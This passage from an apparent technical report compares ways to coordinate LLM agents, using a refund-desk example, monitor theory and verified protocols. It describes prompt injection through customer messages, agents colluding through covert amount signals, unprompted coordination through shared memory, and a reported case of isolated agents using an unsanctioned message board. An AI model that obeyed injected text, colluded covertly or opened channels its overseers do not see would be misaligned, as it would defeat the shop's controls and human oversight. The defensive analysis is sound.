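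In a group chat, all agents see the same conversation and an orchestrator decides who speaks next. In Microsoft's version, the orchestrator copies each new message to every agent and asks the chosen speaker for a reply. The speaker can be chosen by code, such as a fixed rotation, or by a model with instructions. In one sample, the model is prompted to start with a researcher, continue with a writer and finish only when both have "contributed meaningfully". Code ends the chat after four agent messages even if the model would continue.

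A group chat lets Payer read Reviewer's reasons directly. It also lets Payer read the customer's own words, so an instruction hidden in a complaint reaches the agent that can pay. Keeping the payment tool away from Intake then gives much less protection. Handoffs that pass on the full history have the same weakness.

One of Microsoft's samples ends the chat when the reviewer's latest message contains the letters "approve", so "I can't approve this without a photo" would also end it. If the shop's code treated the end of the chat as an approval, the customer would get the money. This is the same error as searching a reply for "true", and a typed field for the decision would prevent it.

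Agents can also coordinate without addressing each other, by writing to a shared file or board. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Linda, a 1985 system in which programs communicated through a shared data store without naming one another, as an early model for this. At the refund desk, Reviewer could write "1182: approved, 40 euros" and Payer could look for such lines. These notes outlast any one agent's context, which helps when an agent restarts. But a plain file does not record who wrote a line, so Intake could add an approval in Reviewer's name.

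### A protocol written into each prompt

Each of these mechanisms relies on instructions. Payer's prompt might tell it to pay only after Reviewer has approved the order and the amount, to pay once, and to call the supervisor if the bank declines the payment. OpenAI recommends adding a standard passage to every agent's prompt so that models understand handoffs. *LLM-as-Code* argues that longer instructions eventually stop helping. In its example of an agent with more than twenty rules, each new rule competes with the others for the model's attention.

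*Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an algorithm a prompt should contain. Sixteen agents in a network, each able to message only its neighbours, had to solve three standard problems. In graph colouring, each agent picks a colour that differs from its neighbours' colours. In matching, agents form pairs. In vertex cover, they choose a set of agents so that every link in the network touches at least one of them.

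The researchers compared five kinds of prompt: one with no algorithm, one that described the algorithm's helper functions in words, and three with pseudocode (a program in informal notation) for the helper functions, the main procedure only, or the complete algorithm. They ran each on 15 networks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models. The figures below are mean errors for Gemini on the easier version of each problem, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better.

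| Guidance in the prompt | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Helper functions in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
| Helper functions in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Main procedure in pseudocode | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| Complete pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |

Complete pseudocode helped with colouring but hurt matching. The vertex-cover differences are mostly within the noise, with standard errors of 0.25 to 0.44. Across these and six harder settings, guidance on helper functions gave the best result in eight of nine cases, while complete pseudocode did worse than no guidance in six. The abstract's claim that partial pseudocode consistently beats no guidance is too strong, because the main procedure alone did worse than no guidance on matching.

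Ordinary code running the same algorithm solved all the easier problems. Models therefore do not reliably execute a correct algorithm they are given, and even the most detailed prompt was often a poor substitute for running the program. On some of the harder problems, Gemini agents beat the code, which was limited to the same small number of message rounds. Of the two small models, Llama improved with any guidance, while Qwen hardly changed. All three models are old or small by current standards, so the exact pattern may not carry over. For a refund desk, the results favour using prompts to explain each agent's task and code to set the order of steps.

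### Conventions that no one wrote down

Prompts from different developers may each be clear but still be incompatible. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must cooperate without any earlier agreement. In its Cat & Dog game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game and earn 1 point. The pair earns 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Bob can also decline to guess and earn half a point.

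The players score 10 if they both know that "light on" means "cat", but it could equally mean "dog". If Bob has to guess the meaning, they score 0 on average, whereas removing the wall guarantees 5. Agents from different models still tended to use the light, and their average scores fell well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either meaning, then used the light for "cat". GPT-5.2 treated the opposite meaning as the natural one and guessed "dog".

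Stronger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B chose the safe option, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy of itself cut its rate of removing the wall from about 75% to about 5%, yet the copies did not share a convention. Renaming the signals from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue" made the GPT models more cautious.

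The researchers also had models write programs that played both roles. A program usually scored well when paired with itself and worse when paired with an independently written one, because each used its own arbitrary rule. Some sorted the words alphabetically, which fails if one agent has a German description, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

With a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, agents in Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall, and failure rates fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. But the instruction also made agents too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option even when they could have worked out a convention during the game.

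These games allow very little communication, while agents in a chat can ask what a message means. The games are closest to systems that join agents from separate companies, where a shop's agent might use "closed" for a refused refund and a payment provider's agent might take it to mean "paid". A developer who controls both sides can largely avoid this problem by defining the word in both prompts or replacing it with a typed field.

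### Cases that no designer foresaw

The argument for letting models coordinate is that no fixed list of steps covers every situation. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a jacket and then mentions that the parcel went to the wrong address. In the state machine for refunds, the only suitable move is to escalate. With handoffs, Reviewer could pass the conversation to an order agent. If that agent found the parcel, the customer might no longer want a refund.

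Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) argues for handoffs using the example of researcher, writer and editor agents that work in a fixed order. This order fails when the writer needs another source. A developer can add a branch in code, but then has to define a typed result for the writer and write an adapter that converts its chat output into that type. With a handoff back to the researcher, the developer writes one line describing when to use it, and the writer's model decides when to hand off. Microsoft argues that models make such decisions better than typed conditions because the choice depends on the conversation, but it gives no measurements.

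Some work can be divided only after it has begun. For example, a team investigating why refunds doubled in March cannot know at the start whether someone will need to read supplier contracts. Microsoft recommends the magentic pattern when the path to a solution is unknown in advance. *LLM-as-Code* concedes this point for open-ended research with no known stages. For finding security flaws, it proposes that a model choose each step and code limit the number of steps.

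Models can also recover from failures that a retry rule would only repeat. If the bank rejects a payment because the customer's account has closed, retrying will not help, but a model that reads the error can ask the customer for another account. A model that can interpret errors can also wrongly decide that one doesn't matter. The benefit is therefore greatest where a bad recovery does little harm, or where a guard checks the model's decision before the payment is made.

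### Fifty decisions in a row

The main argument against model-directed coordination, made in *LLM-as-Code*, is that a model that is usually right at each step will still make a mistake somewhere if the run is long enough. Suppose a run needs *n* control decisions, such as which agent to call next or whether to stop, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all are right is *p*ⁿ. With 50 decisions and *p* = 0.99, it is about 0.61, so roughly two runs in five contain a mistake. With *p* = 0.999, it is about 0.95.

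Better models raise *p*, and a tenfold cut in errors makes a run much more likely to finish without a mistake. But developers also tend to give better models longer tasks, and 500 decisions at 0.999 bring the chance of an error-free run back to 0.61. As *LLM-as-Code* argues, improvement never reduces the chance of a mistake to zero. The 0.99 used here is an illustration, not a measured rate.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, and they probably are not. Suppose nine runs in ten are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per decision, and the tenth is hard, with a rate of 9.1%. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 86% of runs are free of mistakes. For a given average error rate, any such variation between runs raises the share of runs without mistakes. Almost every hard run fails, however, so a builder would want to recognise hard cases and send them to a person.

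A model's decisions can become less reliable as the history of a run grows. *LLM-as-Code* argues that a model in charge has to reread an ever longer history, and that its reasoning weakens well before the context is full. If so, tests on short tasks overestimate the per-decision reliability *p* for longer ones.

A run can end well despite a mistake. In the example from *LLM-as-Code*, a model must fetch eight web pages and write a report on them. Fetching a page twice wastes a few seconds, but skipping one damages the report. At the refund desk, asking twice for an order number is an annoyance, but paying a refund twice breaks a safety property. If only one mistake in ten does lasting damage, a run of 50 decisions, each with a 99% chance of being correct, has a 95% chance of avoiding such damage.

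A check can repair mistakes before they have any effect. Suppose code runs a check after each decision, the check catches a fraction *c* of wrong decisions, and the model then gets one more try. The chance that a decision ends up right is

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *c* · *p*.

With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, *q* is 0.9989, and the chance that all 50 decisions are right rises from 0.61 to about 0.95. Adding the check and second try reduces errors nearly as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many. The result depends heavily on how good the check and the second try are.

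| Assumption | Chance that one decision ends up right | Chance that all 50 do |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.9900 | 0.61 |
| Check catches 90%, second try as good as the first | 0.9989 | 0.95 |
| Check catches 90%, second try right half the time | 0.9945 | 0.76 |
| Check catches 50%, second try as good as the first | 0.9950 | 0.78 |

The third row is realistic if the model misread the task, because it may misread it again. The fourth row might result from using a similar model as the checker, since the two may miss the same errors. *LLM-as-Code* objects that a retry is itself a decision by the model and can go wrong. The calculation includes that risk, but it assumes that code triggers the check every time and that the check comes before the action.

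*LLM-as-Code* supports its argument with a test on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. With the loop in code, an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps, compared with 72.1% on the public leaderboard for the same model with up to 100 steps. The gap is consistent with shorter runs giving fewer chances to go wrong, but the leaderboard entry used a different setup, which may explain part of it. The test was not designed to measure coordination between agents.

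### Where recorded failures begin

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited catalogue of failures. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary, it examined more than 1,600 execution records from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. System-design failures include ambiguous specifications, unclear roles and missing constraints. Misalignment between agents includes communication breakdowns, conflicting goals and agents working from different versions of the state. Verification failures occur when no one checks the output properly.

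Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than the limits of the underlying model. They also write that such systems fail "in production" at rates between 41% and 87%. The records they describe come from frameworks applied to coding, mathematics and general tasks, so those rates are weak evidence about commercial systems in daily use.

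Failures like those in the catalogue can violate the independence assumption. If Reviewer's prompt doesn't define what counts as a defect, every decision that depends on that definition can go wrong for the same reason, and a retry with the same prompt will not help. The 79% share also doesn't mean that code would have prevented those failures. A guard could supply a missing constraint, and a versioned record could keep agents on the same state, but a designer who is unclear about Reviewer's role will write an unclear state machine.

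## What can each design guarantee when an agent departs from the protocol?

A guard protects the refund desk only if Payer has no other way to move money. Suppose Payer's tools include a script that holds the shop's bank password. The guard will still reject a payment without an approval, but Payer can run the script and send the money anyway. Every guarantee that code offers therefore depends on conditions that the code doing the checking must meet, which engineers worked out decades before language-model agents existed.

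### When a checker deserves trust

In 1972 a panel of specialists studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel assumed that some users would be malicious and able to write their own programs. As Anderson reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), it based its defence on the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of permitted uses. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

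- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs, so no access goes around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but that check stopped while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the checker would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse completely and test teams had broken into it several times.

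The refund desk can fail in the same ways. The checker runs every time only if the shop has found every way value can leave it. A guard on refunds doesn't cover a tool that issues vouchers, corrects a price or sends a free replacement. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and the rule holds only if the checker recognises them all.

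Protection from tampering means that no agent can write to the record, the log or the guard's code. Even without malice, a coding agent with access to the shop's repository could weaken a guard while tidying the file that contains it. Anderson also worried about the people who build and maintain the software, because they can leave a hidden way around the checks.

The refund table has eight rows, so a person can check every case. SHERPA also allows a guard that asks a model whether a claim looks genuine. Such a guard fails the size requirement, because nobody can examine how a model with billions of parameters will respond to every possible claim. Attack tests do not substitute for this examination. Anderson observed that when testers fail to break in, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown.

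The reference monitor also relies on assumptions, including that the system identifies each user correctly and that the hardware works. A check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer does not stop a thief who has the customer's password.

### What a monitor can enforce by refusing steps

Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a system's steps, and stops the system when the next step would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so whether a run breaks the rule can't depend on other runs. It can't see later steps either, so it has to stop a run before a step that breaks the rule, even if later steps would have made up for it. It also has to do this after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions forbids certain finite beginnings of runs, which makes it a safety property.

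In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it, just as the refund layer can't make a silent Reviewer answer.

When several monitors run together, the system obeys all their rules, so a shop can add a payment check to TraceFix's monitored design and keep the existing rules on messages and locks. A monitor that tells an agent its step was refused, instead of halting the agent, can't enforce any additional rules.

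Because each run must keep or break the rule on its own, a monitor cannot enforce rules about what agents may learn. Suppose Reviewer approves 40.01 euros when it wants Payer to skip a check and 40.00 otherwise. A monitor cannot identify this signal from a single approval, because whether the amount is a signal depends on what Reviewer would have approved in other circumstances. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that prevents the signal, such as "A refund equals the listed price of one or more items," which also blocks a legitimate partial refund for a small scratch.

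Deadlines are a harder case. "Every request ends within two days" is a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce a rule of this kind by stopping the system, because time passes anyway. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by separating actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

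- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this, because it can watch the clock and refuse logins.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this. It has to let three clock ticks pass, since the delivery may still come in time, and it can't refuse the fourth tick.

At the refund desk, the layer can block proposals, messages and tool calls that pass through it. It can observe but not control the clock, the bank's reply and a model's silence. The layer can enforce rules 1 and 2 because breaking them takes a payment, which it can block. Schneider notes that a limit is enforceable if it counts steps instead of seconds, because a monitor can prevent the next step. Microsoft's cap of ten rounds for a magentic team is such a limit.

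### What a timeout adds

A layer can do more than refuse an agent's steps. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only accept a step or halt the program. They proved that monitors that can also suppress or insert steps can enforce every reasonable infinite renewal property. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. These properties include every safety property, some liveness properties, and some that are neither.

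Ligatti and colleagues also require an enforcer to leave acceptable runs essentially unchanged. A layer that immediately escalated every refund would satisfy rule 3 but not this requirement, because it would take decisions away from a Reviewer that was working properly.

A timeout is a step that the layer inserts when an agent does not answer in time. Suppose the layer sends Reviewer a request about order 1182 at 14:00, with a ten-minute limit. At 14:10 it has no answer, so it commits an escalation, which sends the request to the supervisor. Reviewer sends an approval at 14:12. The layer rejects it because the table lets only the supervisor approve an escalated request.

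The timeout satisfies rule 3, since escalation counts as an end, but it doesn't get the claim reviewed. The layer also declared a failure when Reviewer was only slow, because code can't distinguish a slow agent from a stopped one by waiting. If the desk handles 1,000 requests a day and Reviewer needs more than ten minutes for 5% of them, the supervisor receives 50 extra cases daily. A longer limit would reduce that number but leave customers waiting longer when Reviewer has stopped.

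An editing monitor can insert only actions that code can perform correctly, such as an escalation, a retry or an apology message. It can't enforce "Every customer with a genuine defect gets a refund", because that would require determining which defects are genuine.

### Eight departures under four designs

The table below shows how the four positions between conversation and code handle the seven departures described earlier, and collusion between Reviewer and Payer. "Prevented" means code rules out the harm as long as the checker meets Anderson's requirements. "Detected" means code identifies the departure and can respond, but can't supply what is missing. "Likely avoided" means the outcome depends on what a model does. The monitored column follows TraceFix, and the mediated column follows the refund layer. The entries follow from how each design works and are not measurements.

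| Departure | Free conversation | Protocol in prompts | Monitored | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash during a payment | Not addressed: the chat may not show whether the bank paid | Likely avoided, if a restarted Payer follows an instruction to check with the bank | Not addressed: the monitor doesn't see the payment | Double payment prevented: code repeats the call with the saved key |
| Silence | Likely avoided, if another agent notices and asks again | Likely avoided, if another agent follows an instruction to escalate | Not addressed: refusing messages doesn't produce one | Detected: a timer escalates |
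| Malformed message | Likely avoided: Payer can ask what was meant, but may guess | Likely avoided: the prompt gives a format | Detected if the label is wrong; not addressed if the text is vague | Prevented: the schema check rejects it before it has any effect |
| Action out of turn | Not addressed: there is no agreed order | Likely avoided: the prompt gives the order | Not addressed: the monitor doesn't check the order of steps | Prevented: the guard needs an approval on record |
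| Stale information | Not addressed: two copies of Payer can both read "unpaid" | Not addressed: both copies can check as told and still pay | Likely avoided: a lock admits one copy, if Payer takes it before paying | Prevented: the second commit fails the version check |
| False report of a payment | Likely avoided, if another agent sees the bank's reply | Likely avoided, if the prompt tells an agent to check the receipt | Not addressed: a false "paid" can have the right label | Prevented: only the bank's receipt changes the record |
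| Hostile instruction in a customer's message | Not addressed: any agent may obey it | Likely avoided for familiar tricks | Forged approval from Intake prevented; direct payment not addressed | Payment without an approval prevented; a deceived Reviewer not addressed |
| Collusion between Reviewer and Payer | Not addressed | Not addressed: both can ignore their prompts | Not addressed: they use a permitted channel and label | False approval not addressed; amount and number of payments limited |

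The guarantees in the monitored column are weak mainly because the monitor doesn't cover payment. If the shop adds the check on the payment tool that rule 1 requires, that design also prevents payments out of turn. If the check reserves the payment in the same indivisible step, it also prevents two copies of Payer from both making the payment. A builder can therefore strengthen the guarantees for one dangerous action without having code control the whole conversation.

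"Likely avoided" is a weaker assurance in the row for hostile instructions, because a low failure rate on ordinary messages is weak evidence that an agent will resist a customer who tries a thousand wordings.

Mediation limits harm even when agents try to break the rules. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* assumes that agents may make arbitrary proposals, whether because of a model's error, a faulty tool, an injected instruction or a deliberate attack. Its central theorem states that the declared rules still hold whatever the agents propose. The paper does not cover rules that misstate the real policy, and it leaves liveness to separate work.

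In the mediated design, a Reviewer that approves false claims doesn't need to collude with Payer, which has almost no power. Each order still gets at most one payment, and no payment exceeds the price. But if Reviewer approved all 1,000 requests in a day at an average of 40 euros, the shop would pay out 40,000 euros without breaking rule 1 or rule 2. A daily limit of 5,000 euros would cap the loss. The shop could also require a second approval for large claims, though a second reviewer running on the same model may accept the same false claims. Some protocols reach a sound decision despite a bounded number of hostile members, but a desk with a single reviewer has no honest majority if that reviewer is hostile.

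### Followed the protocol, or did the work?

The false approval gets through because the layer checks only that an approval exists and has the right form. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish a coordination contract, which establishes that an agent followed the prescribed steps and reached a declared end, from a verification contract, which establishes that the result is correct. Writing about agents that produce code, they argue that organisations get into trouble when they treat a fulfilled coordination contract as proof that the result is correct.

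Romanchuk and Bondar sketch a typical program that manages coding agents. The program treats a session as finished when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks are open, and the state has held through at least two confirmations, but code that doesn't compile can meet all three conditions. In a companion sketch, a later step accepts any report that contains "tests: pass", whether the agent ran the tests or only wrote the phrase. They say that both examples are schematic, so the examples show that the error is possible but not how often real products make it.

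Code can fix this by performing the check itself, as Bernstein's scheduler does when it runs the tests before closing a task. At the refund desk, code could confirm that Reviewer opened the customer's photograph. That would only show that the image entered Reviewer's context, not that Reviewer looked for the tear or judged it fairly.

A builder can make false approvals harder by requiring facts that code can compare with other records. If Reviewer has to name the item in the photograph, code can reject an approval that lists a jacket when the order was for shoes. This check catches a careless or confused Reviewer but not a hostile one, which would copy the correct item from the order.

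### Channels that the layer does not control

Agents can also affect each other outside the coordination layer without being prompted to. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store where each could save intermediate results. The prompts described the store as an attachment to the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the four agents each held half of one problem. In one run, one had to find the digit sum of 861298 (34) and the other the digit sum of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1326, but neither was given the other's number.

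The experiment used two versions of the environment. A colleague rebuilt the second from a written protocol without seeing the original code. With a shared store, both agents reported the right product in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores and identical instructions, they never did. An agent typically saved its half under the name used in the task, looked at the store again, found the other half and used it.

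These tasks made the discovery easy, because each agent knew the name of the value it lacked and could finish only by finding it. The study also distinguishes reading another agent's data from intending to communicate. In the run above, information passed between two other agents that were not cooperating. They had independent tasks but had saved results under the same name. One of them read back 77 where it had written 52, judged the value wrong and submitted its own answer.

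The result still matters for a list of permitted channels, because the list should include any shared cache, temporary folder or memory service, even if nobody meant it for messages. According to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR (August 2026), cited by Abrahamsson and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

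In the mediated design, a false approval that Intake left in a shared store might lead Payer to propose a payment, but the guard would check the official record and refuse. Rules 1 and 2 therefore still hold when there is a side channel, as long as the guard reads nothing from it and every payment goes through the guard. The guard does not protect a rule such as "Payer must never see customers' medical details", which any shared file could break.

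Abrahamsson and colleagues advise builders to separate shared state, to give each agent its own named area, and to log access. Separation is a stricter rule of the kind Schneider describes, since it prevents the forbidden flow by removing the place where it could happen. Logging helps only after the flow has occurred. Information can also pass between agents through the coordination layer itself. The action schema that Nasiri and colleagues propose includes a natural-language sentence, which the guard can ignore but another agent may read and follow.

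### What a group of models can offer

A model-directed desk cannot guarantee that any property holds in every run. Tests can only measure a rate, such as the share of runs in which nobody paid without an approval, and that rate applies only under the conditions tested. Abrahamsson and colleagues show how much a single clause in the instructions can change a rate. When the instructions included "check your workspace again before submitting", at least one agent read another's entry in 50 of 50 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without the clause, this happened in 1 of 50 runs, in both versions of the environment.

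Other differences were less visible. One model's rate was 28 points lower in the rebuilt environment, and a model's measured behaviour also changed with how strictly the code read the models' replies. A shop that rewrites a prompt, changes a model or replaces a library should therefore test its desk again. The refund layer's guard doesn't need retesting when the shop rewrites Payer's prompt, because the guard checks whatever Payer proposes.

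Peers can also notice errors that nobody wrote a guard for. Suppose a fault in the purchase database sets the price of order 1182 to zero. The refund layer would reject every approval, since 40 euros is more than the recorded price, and would escalate the request when the timer ran out. If Intake can read both the customer's receipt and the record, it might point out the contradiction at once. Instructing agents to look for contradictions makes this more likely. So does giving the checking agent a different source of information, because a second opinion adds little if both agents read the same wrong summary.

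A model is also more likely to recover from a failure than a fixed retry rule is, as with the customer's closed bank account, but its attempt to recover can break a safety rule. If the bank's usual service is down, an agent might switch to a second payment provider and pay an order that the first had already paid. Payments through either provider therefore have to pass the same guard.

### When the layer itself departs

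The layer can also crash or contain mistakes, and its mistakes are more consistent than a model's. If a programmer writes "less than" instead of "no more than", the guard will refuse every full refund until someone fixes it. If the mistake instead makes the guard accept overpayments, it will allow every one that agents propose.

Proofs reduce this risk but don't cover the running software. Nasiri and colleagues state that their theorems concern an abstract model and don't imply that an implementation matches it. The model also covers only pairwise exchange of facts, one of the three kinds of communication their architecture allows. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* likewise warns that real software has bugs, and recommends wrapping each agent in a separate layer that monitors for the behaviour the proofs exclude. At the refund desk, a short program could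 compare the bank's statement with the approvals every night. It should share no code with the guard, because a bug in shared code could make both miss the same mistake.

If the layer crashes, the safety rules still hold but the liveness rule breaks. While the layer is down, nobody can commit a payment and no timer runs, so requests wait until it restarts. The safety rules hold during a crash only if the layer fails closed, meaning that a missing checker blocks the payment. If a tool pays whenever the checker doesn't answer, the rules go unenforced during every outage. A second copy of the layer could take over, but the two copies would then have to agree on the current record.

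Deleting old data can cause a subtler failure. Schneider notes that a monitor may need to remember everything that has happened so far, while real computers have finite memory, although he expects practical rules to need only modest storage. For example, Rule 2 allows "at most one payment", so the layer must remember every order it has paid. If the shop deletes its refund records after a year but still accepts claims on older orders, a customer could collect a second refund. The shop can safely delete the records only once a guard rejects all claims on orders of that age.

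### Accountability where prevention fails

When the layer can't prevent a departure, a good log lets the shop find it, limit the damage and correct the cause. The log should record which agent proposed what, which version of the record the guard read, and what evidence the agent cited. Agents must not be able to write to the log directly or delete entries. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* meets both requirements by allowing only the deciding code to write to the log, and only by appending entries. The paper does not guarantee that outside facts are logged truthfully, so an entry can prove that Reviewer called the jacket torn but not that it was torn. It also leaves the log's confidentiality to others, which matters at a refund desk, where the log may contain customers' names and complaints.

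Someone also has to read the log. Suppose a person re-examines the photographs for a random 5% of approved refunds. If Reviewer made 100 false approvals in a month, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it made only 10, the chance is about 60%. Both figures assume that the person recognises any false approval in the sample. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a systematic fault but will often miss a few careful frauds. Checking every large refund as well would limit the loss from those frauds.

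A human signature does not settle who was responsible either. Romanchuk and Bondar compare how fast decisions arrive with how fast a person can properly understand them. They argue that above some ratio, people keep approving work without examining it, and nobody has both the authority to decide and the knowledge to answer for the decision. At the refund desk, a supervisor who needs ten minutes to review a case carefully can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, fewer than the 50 daily timeouts in the earlier example. With 200 cases, the supervisor would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and an approval after a glance would look the same in the log as one after a careful check.

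Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated checks can make this worse, because the reviewer has more passing results to rely on but no more time. They argue from a model of limited attention and offer no measurements. The effect also depends on how the shop uses its checks. If code refuses every claim made after the deadline, the supervisor has more time for the rest, but if it only marks each claim as passing or failing that check, the supervisor's workload stays the same.

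They propose to stop treating each signature as proof of understanding, and to make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the system as a whole. At the refund desk, a named manager could be responsible for the refund policy, the daily limit and the results of the random checks, with the authority to suspend automatic payments when too many checks find a false approval.

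## Can a protocol be proved correct before it runs, even one that a model wrote?

A person can check the refund table row by row, because one layer makes every decision and handles proposals one at a time. Checking gets much harder when agents run side by side and send each other messages. Such a protocol can work in every order of events that its developer tried and still get stuck in another. Suppose Reviewer writes to Payer after an approval but only to Intake after a refusal. If Payer's program waits for a message about every request, the first refusal leaves it waiting forever.

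A developer can rule out such errors before any agent runs, either by writing the protocol in a language that cannot express them or by having a program search every possible order of events.

### One program for the whole group

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, take the approach of a restricted language. Their Python framework, ZipperGen, lets a developer write one global workflow, a single program that describes what every agent does and which messages pass between them. Besides putting steps in sequence, the language has four constructs:

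- `msg A(x) -> B(y)`: agent A sends the value `x`, and agent B stores it as `y`.
- `act A: y = f(x)`: agent A carries out the step `f` by itself.
- `if c@B`: agent B alone evaluates the condition `c` and picks a branch.
- `while c@B`: agent B alone decides whether to go round a loop again.

The step `f` can be a model call, a tool call or a person's decision. Each is an opaque typed function, meaning that the workflow fixes its input and output types but not the content of its answer. A proof about the workflow therefore holds whatever the model replies. The annotation `@B` names the owner of a branch or loop.

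A procedure called projection then turns the global workflow into a local program for each agent. A `msg` line becomes a send in A's program and a receive in B's, and does not appear in any other agent's program. An `act` line appears only in the program of the agent that performs it. Branches and loops need more care because only the owner can see the condition.

### Why the owner has to announce its choice

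Bollig and colleagues illustrate the problem with four agents. Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If it does, Planner sends it to Reviewer, a human, who sends a critique to Orchestrator. If it doesn't, Planner records that it skipped the review. In both cases Planner then sends the plan to Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to Orchestrator. Orchestrator writes a summary from the result and the critique.

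Planner's decision is private. Without further information, Reviewer can't tell whether to wait for a plan, and Orchestrator can't tell whether to wait for a critique. Projection solves this by adding control messages that announce the choice. For the branch, it produces these local programs:

| Agent | Local program for the branch |
|---|---|
| Planner | Send "true" or "false" to Reviewer and Orchestrator. If true, send the plan to Reviewer. If false, record that there was no review. |
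| Reviewer | Wait for Planner's choice. If true, receive the plan, write a critique and send it to Orchestrator. If false, do nothing. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for Planner's choice. If true, receive the critique. If false, keep the default text "no review". |
| Executor | Nothing |

Projection makes every agent in either branch of the workflow a recipient, except the owner. Executor appears in neither branch, so it gets no announcement.

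A run can also get stuck if each agent processes whatever message arrives first. Planner sends the plan to Reviewer and then immediately to Executor, so Reviewer and Executor work at the same time. If Executor finishes first, Orchestrator takes the result when it should have taken the critique next, and the run has no valid way to continue. With the announcement, Orchestrator's program waits for the critique first and leaves the result in its queue.

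Some protocols cannot be implemented correctly without announcements. Bollig and colleagues give the example of a loop in which agent A tosses a coin to decide whether to continue, and agent B does one step on each round. B has to stop after the same number of rounds as A, but no ordinary message carries that number, so any correct implementation must send B a signal on every round.

At the refund desk, Reviewer would decide whether to approve or refuse a refund. Because Payer appears in the approval branch, projection would ensure that Payer is notified of refusals too, so it would never wait for an approval that isn't coming.

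### What the theorem covers

The main theorem is that the projected programs can together produce every complete run that a global workflow *P* describes, with only control messages added. Conversely, deleting the control messages from any complete run of the programs gives a run that *P* describes. The theorem holds for every well-typed workflow, meaning mainly that senders and receivers agree on the types of their messages. Bollig and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

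Deadlock-freedom follows from a lemma that Bollig and colleagues also use to prove this theorem. They define a set of local programs as deadlock-free if every partial run can be extended to a complete one. This guarantees that a finish always remains possible, which is weaker than a guarantee that the agents will finish. In particular, the proofs leave out:

- loops that never end, because the theorem assumes that every `while` condition eventually becomes false
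- model calls that never return, which Bollig and colleagues name as future work together with timeouts
- unfair scheduling, in which the system keeps running some agents and never gets round to others
- the correctness of any answer, tool result or overall outcome

A developer can prevent endless loops by capping the number of rounds. In the paper's example, two models discuss a diagnosis until they agree or a counter in the loop's condition reaches a fixed limit. The proof of deadlock-freedom doesn't guarantee this limit, which depends on ordinary code adding one to the counter each round.

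### Older work on the same idea

Projection comes from research on communicating programs. In choreographic programming, a programmer writes a global description, called a choreography, and a compiler projects it into local programs (*Two Sides of the Same Proof*, 2026). *Mech* (2026) derives deadlock-freedom for such programs from the correctness of projection.

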